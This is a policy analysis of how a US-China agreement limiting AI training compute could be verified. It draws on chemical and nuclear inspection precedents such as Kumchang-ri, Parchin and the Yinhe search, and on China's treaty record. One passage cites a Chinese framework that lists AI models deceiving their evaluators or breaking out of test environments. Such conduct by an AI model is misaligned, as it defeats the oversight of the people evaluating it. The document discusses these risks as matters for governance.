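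Inspectors would then follow the pipes and cables to the few rooms worth seeing. Ten thousand H100s, at four eight-chip servers per rack, would fill a little over 300 racks. Inspectors could recognize the dense racks and the mass of network cables between them even if the host had covered everything else in the room. They could then open a random sample of servers, as at a declared site, and use it to estimate the number of chips. They could stop counting at the agreed limit, so that the exact total stayed secret.

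| Check | What the base gives away | Innocent explanations for a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the perimeter | Little that satellites miss, apart from sounds and working hours | Factories, heating plants, ordinary data centers |
| Electricity feed | Total demand, its daily rhythm and which lines to cut in an attack | Radars, wind tunnels, ships in port, ordinary computing |
| Cooling equipment | Weak points in the cooling and the location of important rooms | Ordinary servers, scientific supercomputers, radar electronics |
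| Selected rooms | Layout, staffing and some of the building's function | Scientific supercomputers, other dense racks without AI chips |
| Chip count | The computer's design, suppliers and approximate capacity | Other uses of the same chips, such as weapons simulation |

El Capitan, the supercomputer the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, illustrates the difficulty in the last row. It has more than 40,000 AMD chips, each with about the same top speed as an H100 in the number format common in AI training. An inspector who counted them would find about four times the suspected capacity but could not tell from the count whether the machine had modeled warheads or trained an AI. An agreement would have to list such machines or exempt them.

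The sequence is therefore less intrusive for bases with little computing than for the most secret ones. Inspectors might clear a barracks or an ordinary airfield at the fence. The US National Security Agency's data center in Utah, reportedly designed for 65 MW, would look suspicious at each of the first three checks whatever its computers do, so inspectors would ask to see inside.

### How managed access would work

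The Chemical Weapons Convention lists in detail the measures a state may take to protect secrets during a challenge inspection. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to chemicals relevant to the treaty. It may offer access to a random selection of buildings or rooms, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The treaty also gives states the right to manage access during routine visits to many ordinary chemical plants, so this right is not limited to military sites.

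**Shrouding** means covering whatever the inspectors do not need to see. The chemical treaty lets the host cover computers, which would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection. An AI agreement would need to let the host cover screens, labels and weapons consoles, but require it to leave the outline of each rack visible, along with its power and network cables. If even the outline was secret, inspectors could measure the current in the power cable running under the cover.

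**Random selection** lets inspectors choose some of the rooms while the host keeps the rest closed. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and inspectors may pick 10. If the chips fill four rooms, the inspectors have a 70 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If newer, more compact racks fit into a single room, the chance falls to 25 percent. Checking the cooling first can improve those odds. If large pipes lead to only five rooms, picking four of them gives an 80 percent chance of finding that single room. The inspectors should also enter as soon as they choose, since the host could wheel racks into another room.

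**Sealed instruments** measure something secret but display only the answer to an agreed question. Around 2000, engineers working with the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes that measured radiation from plutonium in a closed container and showed a green or red light. Inspectors could confirm that the object met agreed criteria without learning its design. A similar box could read power and cooling sensors and show only whether a building was using more than 10 MW. The inspectors would worry that the host had rigged the sensors, and the host would worry about a hidden transmitter. To check for one, the host could take apart a random sample of the boxes, as with the meters at declared sites.

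Using inspectors from third countries, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would keep each country's officers out of the other's bases. The inspectors might still share what they saw with a friendly government. They would also have to recognize both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and many people with that expertise work for companies that depend on one of the two countries.

**The duty to offer an alternative** applies when the host refuses full access. Under the chemical treaty, the host must then make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. For large AI installations, a state with nothing to hide can do this particularly well by showing how little power the closed rooms can receive. Suppose it keeps 40 rooms closed but shows that the cables to each can carry at most 100 kilowatts.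 At one kilowatt per chip, the rooms together could run only about 4,000 H100s, well below the suspected number.

Using power supply to decide which buildings to inspect only works if the agreed limit on chips is high. Sixteen H100s, the most that one draft agreement would allow at an unmonitored site, need only about 20 kilowatts. Almost any server room on a base has that much power, so inspectors would have to look inside all of them.

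### Kumchang-ri, 1999 and 2000

The United States tested some of these ideas in North Korea after its intelligence agencies found a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from the Yongbyon nuclear center. A new reactor there would have broken the 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium program. A South Korean opposition lawmaker claimed the site would produce enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*.

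North Korea first demanded $300 million for access to the suspect site at Geumchang-ri. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999) gives the terms the two sides announced on 16 March. An American team could visit in May and return for as long as Washington had concerns, with access to the entire site each time. The United States promised a potato-growing project but denied that it was paying for access. It also announced 400,000 tons of food aid the day before the team's trip began, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* puts the food North Korea received after the inspection at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million. Washington called the food humanitarian aid, but critics saw it as payment for access. The United States and China could hardly buy access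 to each other's bases this way, so their agreement would have to set the terms of access in advance.

The 14 Americans faced very little managed access. According to the State Department report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they spent three days at the site, set their own pace and route, and measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex. Above ground, they photographed only the buildings the two sides had agreed on. They found unfinished tunnels, mostly bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The tunnels did not suit a Yongbyon-type reactor, but FAS notes that the site could have supported one after substantial modifications. A second team found nothing new in May 2000 and reported "unhampered access", according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*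 (2000).

Critics thought North Korea had used the months of bargaining to clear the site. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports their claim that satellites had shown more vehicles and people there before the visit. State Department spokesman James Rubin answered, in the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) of 28 May, that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would install such equipment. This reply is fairly strong because it is difficult to remove a reactor and leave bare rock behind, but it would be weaker for a hall full of servers, which are easier to remove.

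The team never established what the tunnels were for, and Rubin said in June that suspicions remained. An inspection can answer a narrow question without settling a wider one. It can also embarrass the accuser, as North Korea's news agency soon pointed out. The National Interest's *U.S. Failures in North Korea* suggests that the Americans may have expected a nuclear facility because of worst-case intelligence assessments.

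A clean result at one site also gave no information about other places. The North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker, U.S. House of Representatives* (1999), by nine Republican members of Congress, cites an estimate of 8,000 underground structures in North Korea. In 2010 the country showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

Measuring the tunnels was useful because a reactor needs a chamber of a certain size and shape. Chips fit into rooms of almost any shape, so inspectors looking for them would have had to rely on the lack of power and cooling to rule them out. The yearly return visits would also be too far apart for an AI agreement, since a training run can take only months, while a reactor takes years to build.

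### Parchin and the 2015 Iran deal

At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, Iran gave inspectors far less access. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000 to contain test explosions for a nuclear weapons program. Its inspectors had visited the complex twice in 2005. On the first visit, Iran let them choose one of four areas, and they picked five buildings in it. They found nothing, but satellite images had not yet drawn their attention to the building they later suspected. Inspectors gain little from choosing rooms or buildings freely if the suspect one is not among the options.

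The IAEA asked for access to the building in February 2012 and got it three and a half years later. Satellite images taken in between showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015).

Under a confidential arrangement made in July 2015, Iranians took the samples at Parchin themselves. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* says that inspectors directed the work without being physically present. The IAEA maintained that it had ensured the samples came from the right place and had tracked them afterwards. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, and his head of safeguards then visited the building on 20 September. They saw no cylinder but noticed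 recent refurbishment, an unusual floor and an incomplete ventilation system.

Iran said that it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no trace of such chemicals, but they did contain two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium. These were too few for the IAEA to conclude that anyone had used nuclear material there. Newly acquired satellite images supported the earlier evidence of a cylinder. The agency rejected Iran's explanation but could not prove its suspicion, and it concluded that the building work had "seriously undermined" verification.

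Both sides of the argument over Iran found fault with this. FDD (2017) objected that Iran had cleaned the site for years and taken its own samples, and argued that the particles pointed to undeclared uranium. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* argued instead that the agency had in effect withdrawn its claim about the cylinder's purpose. That goes too far, since the IAEA still reported that the cylinder matched the design of an explosives chamber. The complaint about the samples is more serious, although the results contradicted Iran's story. The delay probably did more harm than the way Iran took the samples.

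The nuclear deal that Iran concluded on the same day as the Parchin arrangement had separate rules for access to suspicious sites. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access in writing, but only to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities and other violations of the deal. The rules did not exempt military sites, but they barred requests aimed at interfering with military activities. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern, and if the two sides disagreed, a commission could decide within the 24-day procedure. Iran agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries that it had diplomatic relations with, which left out Americans. The IAEA does not appear to have ever taken an access dispute to the commission, so nobody knows whether Iran would have obeyed a decision against it.

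Inspectors can often detect uranium even after a long delay. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited three other undeclared locations in Iran while investigating nuclear work from before 2003. Samples from all three showed that processed uranium had been there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. AI chips leave no such residue, so a delay like the one at Parchin would hinder an AI inspection far more.

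Letting the host's own staff do the work may still be useful in a room that no foreigner may enter. Soldiers could open servers while inspectors watched by video from next door. But the host could film a different room, whereas at Parchin Iran could not control what the laboratory found once it had handed over the samples. Inspectors could make that deception harder by supplying the camera and requiring one uninterrupted shot that starts at a door they can see. They could also check some of the films in person. In September 2015 Iran showed the IAEA short videos of three workshops that the agency had linked to missile warhead designs. Two were still operating, and two weeks later Iran invited the inspectors to visit both.

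## What China has accepted and refused

China's government does not appear to have published a position on letting foreigners inspect its data centers, so the best guide to its likely limits is how it has treated inspections in other fields. Its most recent overview is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), the country's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. In it, the government supports verification under several treaties but treats openness about its own nuclear forces as voluntary. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2026) sums up the policy as "fair, cooperative, balanced and effective" arms control, which is too general to show what inspectors could do.

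Some of the limits below come from Beijing's own words, while outsiders have inferred others.

| Position | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| Challenge inspections must not harm security interests unrelated to the treaty | Stated, on signing the chemical treaty in 1993 |
| Using spies to support verification is an abuse | Stated, on signing the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 |
| Each state decides for itself how open to be about its nuclear forces | Stated, in the 2025 white paper |
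| The countries with the largest nuclear arsenals must cut first | Stated, in the 2025 white paper |
| American offers to limit AI are a trap | Inferred, by a former US national security adviser |
| Foreign inspectors may not enter military data centers | Inferred from treaty practice and secrecy laws |

### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993 American intelligence reported that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship bound for the Persian Gulf, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then the chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, describes the case in an oral history excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018). He and his colleagues thought their intelligence was "solid gold", but feared that China would get rid of the evidence if they spoke up too early, so they waited until the ship had left Chinese ports. Meanwhile they asked China's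 Foreign Ministry whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical to Iran, and the ministry replied that it did not.

According to Tkacik, customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list but could not open it because the containers stood too close together. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship for the 12 hours it spent in port. The United States therefore had a much more precise target than it probably would for a hidden data center.

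The dispute became public in early August. The Roanoke Times' *Chinese Ship Stopped by U.S* (1993) reports that an assistant foreign minister said China had investigated and found the charge groundless, and that he suggested a joint inspection at the first port where the ship unloaded. Tkacik remembers China refusing a search at first because the ship was sovereign. Both accounts may be true of different moments, but the 1993 report is better evidence than a recollection eight years later.

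Washington stood by its claim. One intelligence official spoke of "tens of tons" of chemicals in the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993). Secretary of State Warren Christopher said, "We're determined to inspect the ship", and China accused the United States of acting as a "self-appointed international policeman", according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which spent 24 days in international waters. The Independent reported that the two governments discussed letting a neutral third party board the ship. China offered to let the cargo be checked at Dubai.

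The ship docked at Dammam, Saudi Arabia, on 27 August. Saudi officials led the search, with Chinese officials taking part and American experts in support. Tkacik says the Americans went straight to the suspect container and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". The inspectors then searched the rest of the roughly 600 containers. Beijing announced on 2 September that they had found nothing, while the State Department still said the search needed several more days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993). On 4 September, all three governments signed a certificate that the cargo contained no chemical weapons materials.

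The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reports that the State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologize. The ship's owner demanded $12.93 million. The United States answered that China had consented to the search and that American officials had warned beforehand that they would not accept financial liability, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012).

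After the inspection found nothing, some officials in Washington told the Los Angeles Times that the chemicals had been aboard and that somebody had secretly unloaded them or thrown them into the sea. Hua Di, a Chinese arms-control researcher at Stanford, said in 1994 that the Chinese side had removed the chemicals and assumed that the American agent would update his report. He denied that China had planned a trap, according to the Stanford University News Service. His account would explain both the cargo list and the empty container, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. Tkacik never found out whether China had set the Americans up or they had been unlucky.

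Chinese officials almost immediately used the case against other American accusations. Washington had recently imposed sanctions over missile parts that it said China had sent to Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* describes how officials in Beijing used the same words for both allegations so that the mistake about the ship would discredit the missile claim. The Foreign Ministry also demanded a public apology. Tkacik says the Chinese have cited the Yinhe ever since as a reason to disregard American intelligence. Chinese media have also claimed that the United States cut off the ship's GPS signal, and they cite this as a reason for building BeiDou, China's own satellite navigation system.

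One accusation was wrong, but months later a search in Saudi Arabia reportedly did find banned chemicals in cargo from China, this time on a German ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*. In 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese individuals and companies for aiding Iran's chemical weapons effort, and China's Foreign Ministry called the measures "totally groundless".

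For an AI agreement, the terms of the Yinhe search matter as much as its result. China let foreigners open the ship's containers when a third country was in charge, Chinese officials were present and all sides signed the finding. However, it did so under naval pressure, and the search was entirely one-sided. A data center, unlike a ship, cannot be moved to a neutral port for inspection. If an American tip about a Chinese air base turned out to be wrong, Beijing could cite that error alongside the Yinhe case, and the next request would be harder to make.

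### Chemical inspections

China had reservations about the Chemical Weapons Convention before it signed. In 1987 its delegate at the disarmament talks in Geneva called for effective verification that would also protect commercial and technical secrets in the chemical industry. In August 1992 another delegate, Hou Zhitong, complained that the draft covered an extremely large number of plants with no connection to weapons. He called the inclusion of facilities for "space chemistry" totally unreasonable. At the signing in January 1993, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said the treaty had drawbacks, "especially concerning verification". The Nuclear Threat Initiative records all of these statements.

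China worried that a state could misuse challenge inspections to look at secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it attached a declaration to its signature of the Chemical Weapons Convention warning against such abuse. By joining the convention, however, China formally agreed to challenge inspections anywhere on its territory, including military sites. No member has ever requested one, so nobody knows how China would behave when inspectors arrived.

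China's record with routine inspections is much longer. It had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, according to the white paper, which says China has the most declared plants and has received the most inspections of any member. (A 2023 statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the General Debate*, gives 621 industrial inspections, but this is probably the total for all kinds.) An official Chinese report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* ("Report on China's implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention"), counted 429 inspections by the end of 2015, so China received about 30 a year from 2016 to 2024.

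These visits are limited in ways that suit the host. The plants are on a declared list, inspectors usually give ordinary plants two to five days' notice, and they check for a defined set of chemicals. Similar visits to declared data centers would not be an entirely new kind of intrusion for Beijing, although a meter that runs all year would be more intrusive than an occasional visit.

China even asks for more inspections of the chemical weapons that Japanese troops left there in large numbers at the end of the Second World War, which Japan is responsible for destroying. In *中国代表团团长谈践大使在《禁止化学武器公约》第28届缔约国大会一般性辩论中的发言*, Tan (2023), China's ambassador to the OPCW, welcomed 12 inspections of the destruction work that year and a further increase the next. In *中国代表团团长谈践大使出席禁化武组织第109届执理会一般性辩论发言*, Tan (2025) urged the organization to step up its supervision. China's enthusiasm is easy to understand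 because these inspections put pressure on Japan and, although they bring foreign inspectors into China, mainly examine Japan's failings.

China is less willing to accept inspections that assign blame. In 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to create a team that would identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In its 2023 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that some countries had forced this vote and bypassed procedures agreed by consensus. It also argued that the team's evidence lacked a complete chain of custody, the record of who has handled a sample from collection to laboratory. Requiring such a record is fair, and an AI agreement could meet this standard for chips by filming each one and recording its serial number. The objection to voting is harder to satisfy. In Tan (2025), *中国代表团团长谈践大使在禁化武组织第110届执理会一般性辩论的发言*, the ambassador said that neither the biggest fists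 nor the most votes should decide.

China also resists a heavier burden on its factories. In 2008 its ambassador told members that they should strengthen industrial verification only gradually, and in 2023 the Foreign Ministry still opposed additional burdens on industry. China has a practical reason to object, since the country with the most plants would receive many of the extra visits. The country with the most declared data centers, which might well be the United States, could make the same complaint about an AI agreement.

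### Votes and spies in the test-ban treaty

Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had to decide what evidence could justify an inspection. China's chief negotiator was Sha Zukang, according to Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*. He had also represented China in the Yinhe dispute in 1993, three years before the treaty talks ended.

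The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. China wanted requests for inspections to rest on data from this network. It objected to the use of national technical means, such as satellites, because few countries had satellites as good as America's and allowing such evidence would favor the strongest states. It objected even more to the use of human spies. Negotiators agreed to allow technical intelligence if a state gathered it in line with generally recognized principles of international law, including respect for sovereignty. When China signed, it declared its firm opposition to any abuse of verification, including the use of espionage or human intelligence.

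The same rule would cause more trouble in an AI agreement. Instruments far outside a country can detect an underground nuclear explosion by the shaking it causes. A data center of a few megawatts may give no such signal, so the best evidence might come from an engineer, a supplier or an intercepted message. If the agreement barred human sources, the inspecting state might know where a site was and still be unable to request a visit. It could try to get around the rule by using an informant's tip to aim a satellite and then submitting only the picture. China would probably suspect this, and the picture of a small site might show only an ordinary roof.

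Voting was the other dispute. American negotiators wanted an inspection to go ahead unless a majority of the 51-member Executive Council voted to stop it. China wanted a two-thirds majority to approve each one, or 34 votes. In August 1996 the two governments settled on 30 votes in favor. This makes it easier to block a request than under the chemical treaty:

| Treaty | Vote required | What defeats a request |
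|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 members to stop an inspection | 31 votes against it |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 members to approve an inspection | 22 members who vote no, abstain or stay away |

China signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it has not entered into force. The inspections have therefore taken place only as exercises, some of which China has joined. Many of the monitoring stations are operating, however. According to the white paper, five stations in China have received certification since December 2016, and another, in Kunming, followed in August 2025.

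In a multilateral treaty, China accepted permanent instruments on its soil that send readings abroad, an arrangement close to continuous metering. China operates the instruments, and every major power is subject to the same rules. But during a disagreement over the terms for operating its certified stations, their data stopped flowing in 2018 and did not resume until late August 2019. A host can always turn off a meter, though the other party would notice at once.

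### Inspections of Chinese soldiers

The best evidence that China will sometimes open military sites to foreign inspectors is its April 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The agreement limits conventional forces within 100 kilometers of China's borders with the other four countries. The parties exchange data on troops and weapons in this zone, and each side may inspect the other. Inspectors from the former Soviet states have visited Chinese units there, and Chinese officers have inspected theirs.

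This arrangement has no large international organization behind it, so Beijing must not consider a multilateral body an absolute requirement. It is reciprocal and covers things an inspector can count, such as soldiers and tanks, within an agreed strip of land that excludes most of China's territory. China negotiated it with neighbors while relations were improving, and both sides wanted a quiet border. A challenge inspection by the United States at a base of its choice would differ on nearly all these points. American inspections of Chinese computing at a few listed military sites might be a closer match, though nothing in the public record suggests that China has considered them.

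### Limited openness in nuclear affairs

China is more guarded about its own nuclear facilities. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognized nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force. China's version mainly requires reports on nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons, and does not give the IAEA a general right to short-notice visits across China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five powers to accept inspections, and China, like the other four, chose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

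Beijing holds back because openness puts the weaker side at greater risk. Suppose one country has 40 missiles and an enemy knows the location of 20. A surprise attack might destroy those 20, and the rest could strike back. If the country published every location, the attacker could aim at all 40. A rival with a thousand missiles could publish the same information and lose little, since its opponent could destroy only a small fraction of them. Chinese specialists such as Li Bin of Tsinghua University have long explained China's secrecy about numbers in roughly this way.

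The white paper makes the argument official policy. It says that each country should decide voluntarily how transparent to be, according to its own security situation, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. It calls China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first the most practical measure of transparency, though an inspector cannot check such a promise. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that the white paper gives only a limited account of why China is building up its arsenal. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks detailed nuclear transparency was never likely.

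The argument applies to some AI secrets more than others. A 100 MW data center is visible from space, so China would lose little by giving its address. A list of the chips inside would reveal more, because it could show how many usable chips Huawei can supply, how fast they are and how many Nvidia chips have reached China despite American export controls. Washington could then tighten those controls where they are weakest. No Chinese official appears to have made this case in public, but it follows easily from the nuclear argument. But the weaker party also stands to gain more if an agreement slows the leader down, and it would need some openness from both sides to be sure the leader had slowed down.

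China has applied the same reasoning to nuclear arms talks with Washington. In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join its negotiations with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said China would be happy to take part as soon as the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The two governments held a rare meeting on arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2025 it called three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia neither reasonable nor realistic. At that time, according to independent estimates, China had about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700, not counting retired ones.

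According to the white paper, all nuclear powers should join such negotiations "when conditions are ripe", after those with the largest arsenals have made drastic cuts. Applied to AI, the same principle would put most of the early burden on the United States. If the United States hypothetically had 10 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million, a freeze would preserve a five-to-one American lead, and Beijing might reject it. Washington would reject an equal ceiling of 2 million, since the United States would have to shut down four fifths of its capacity. China has proposed no ratio for chips, so this account of its position is an inference from its nuclear policy.

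China suspended a security dialogue over a dispute about Taiwan that was unrelated to the dialogue's subject. Inspectors who depended on political goodwill for each visa could lose their access in the same way.

### What the secrecy laws would mean for inspectors

An inspector in China would ask questions that domestic law may forbid people to answer. China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, makes it espionage to steal documents or data that bear on national security and interests, or to supply them unlawfully to foreigners, even if they are not classified. The law does not define those interests. The revised State Secrets Law, which took effect in May 2024, also covers "work secrets", information below the level of a state secret that could still do harm if disclosed. People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and some restrictions continue after they change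 jobs.

China's data laws could also restrict the sharing of meter readings with foreign inspectors. Companies must pass a government security assessment before they export what the authorities consider important data, and electricity or network records from a large AI site could easily qualify. The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give stored data to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An inspectorate may not count as such a body, but an operator would be unlikely to take the risk without written instructions.

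Treaty inspectors can receive immunity, as the OPCW's do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the engineers they interview would not have it. An engineer who explained where missing servers had gone might fear prosecution even if the agreement required the answer, particularly if they had gone to a military site. Whistleblowers would be in greater danger. Even people who study public records have reason for caution. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. A search for an undeclared data center through suppliers, shell companies and job advertisements would use many of the same methods.

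Inspections remain legally possible despite China's secrecy laws. China has admitted hundreds of chemical inspectors under its existing system, and its legislature could write exceptions for an AI agreement. These exceptions would have to protect staff as well as inspectors, and prevent officials from classifying a chip count after someone requests it. China has not said how its secrecy laws would apply to AI inspections, so these conclusions are inferences from the laws and how the authorities have enforced them.

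### The Geneva talks and the suspicion of a trap

The US and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In its own summary of the meeting, China said it had protested American restrictions on its AI industry. Both accounts indicate that Beijing most wanted to discuss these restrictions, although only the Americans describe this as a way of avoiding discussion of runaway AI.

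Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that the Chinese "naturally view" American proposals to limit any capability "as being a trap". This is an American official's reading, and no Chinese leader has publicly said this about AI. It fits the turn to export controls in Geneva. It is also compatible with the November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal", because that agreement left China free to develop AI as it liked and included no verification.

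American officials have suspicions of their own. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said people in Washington often ask whether China's talk of practical applications is cover for an AGI program "hidden in the mountains somewhere". According to the newspaper, most insiders believe that Beijing's instructions to its companies reflect its real aims. But because of this suspicion, an American government might insist on access to undeclared sites, the demand Beijing is most likely to see as a trap.

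In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for developers to pace their work on the most advanced models. On 14 September Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about such calls and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, thinks the spokesman was responding to the framing, not taking a position on any particular mechanism. That seems right, because the essay also proposed blocking chip sales to China, and Beijing was unlikely to endorse a slowdown that came with a plan to keep it behind.

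Two weeks later China took a friendlier tone. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue the intergovernmental dialogue on AI on the basis of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and that the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). He did not mention limits or inspections. The insistence on reciprocity matches China's treaty record. The preference for the United Nations would fit poorly with a two-party deal, though China's agreement with its Central Asian neighbors suggests it does not always insist on a UN role.

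Chinese officials no longer dismiss the underlying dangers as theoretical. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, lists the dangers of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. Zhao points out that the framework is only guidance and gives independent evaluators no right to continuing access. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public. Beijing therefore does not object in principle to inspecting its own companies, but it has not accepted inspections by anyone else.

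Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in Venice in calling for research into methods that would let states verify safety claims made by developers, and potentially by other states. A similar group met in Shanghai in July 2025 and asked governments for red lines that others could verify. These statements show that verification is not a taboo subject in China. However, neither statement mentions surprise visits to military sites, and no Chinese official appears to have publicly proposed a way to verify a limit on AI development.

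## What the United States demands and what it would refuse

The American fear is that China would sign an agreement, restrain its visible AI companies, and keep training models at a military base or in a disguised building until it had a lead the United States could not overcome. For that to happen, the Chinese state would have to want such a program, get the chips for it, and keep it secret for long enough. The resulting model would also have to give China a decisive advantage before anyone could catch up. People who raise this fear tend to argue for one or two of these conditions and assume the others.

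### The case for the fear

Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The company added that developers would have an enormous incentive to cheat, because whoever continued while the others paused could take the lead. Goldstein notes that Anthropic does not mention China in this part of its analysis. The warning would apply equally to an American laboratory.

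The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that monitoring technology can support an agreement only if each side is highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centers.

The best-documented evidence about China concerns military use of civilian computers. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the government encourages civilian companies and institutes to share technology with the armed forces. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin because it believed they contributed to nuclear weapons work. In 2021 it accused seven more organizations, four of them supercomputing centers, of supporting the military and restricted exports to them too. These centers were publicly known, so the cases suggest that a declared Chinese data center might do military work, a problem metering is meant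 to help address. They are much weaker evidence that China would build a hidden data center.

When Americans discuss China's past compliance, they often cite Xi's 2015 promise to Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) recalls the optimism of that time and finds less of it today. The promise came with no inspections, so the disappointment is a reason to want them, but it is little evidence of how China would behave if it had to admit inspectors.

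An accusation about nuclear testing is closer to the AI case. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had carried out a nuclear test in June 2020 and muffled it to avoid detection. China denied this, and the head of the test-ban treaty's monitoring organization said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. If DiNanno was right, China has already done something similar to what Washington fears, but the public evidence does not settle whether he was.

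China might also have the chips. Lohn says Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. At $30,000 each, one billion dollars would buy about 33,000 H100s, more than three times the number at the hidden 10,000-chip site considered earlier. Smugglers probably charge more, and most of their customers presumably want the chips for commercial work. But smuggled chips are the ones most likely to be missing from any list China gave the United States.

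### Why some experts think it overstated

Lohn himself considers it a mistake to assume that China shares the American fixation on the most advanced AI systems. He says American companies want the most capable AI at any cost, while Chinese companies try to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses. As of April 2026, China had bought none of the American AI chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. In November Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

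A government rushing to build the most powerful AI would probably have bought those chips. But as Lohn acknowledges, it might have held back for fear of depending on a supplier that could cut it off. In any case, a covert program would avoid chips that appear in American sales records.

Money also constrains Chinese AI companies. Matt Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public were worth about $20 billion. This constraint matters less for a state program, which could draw on the military budget.

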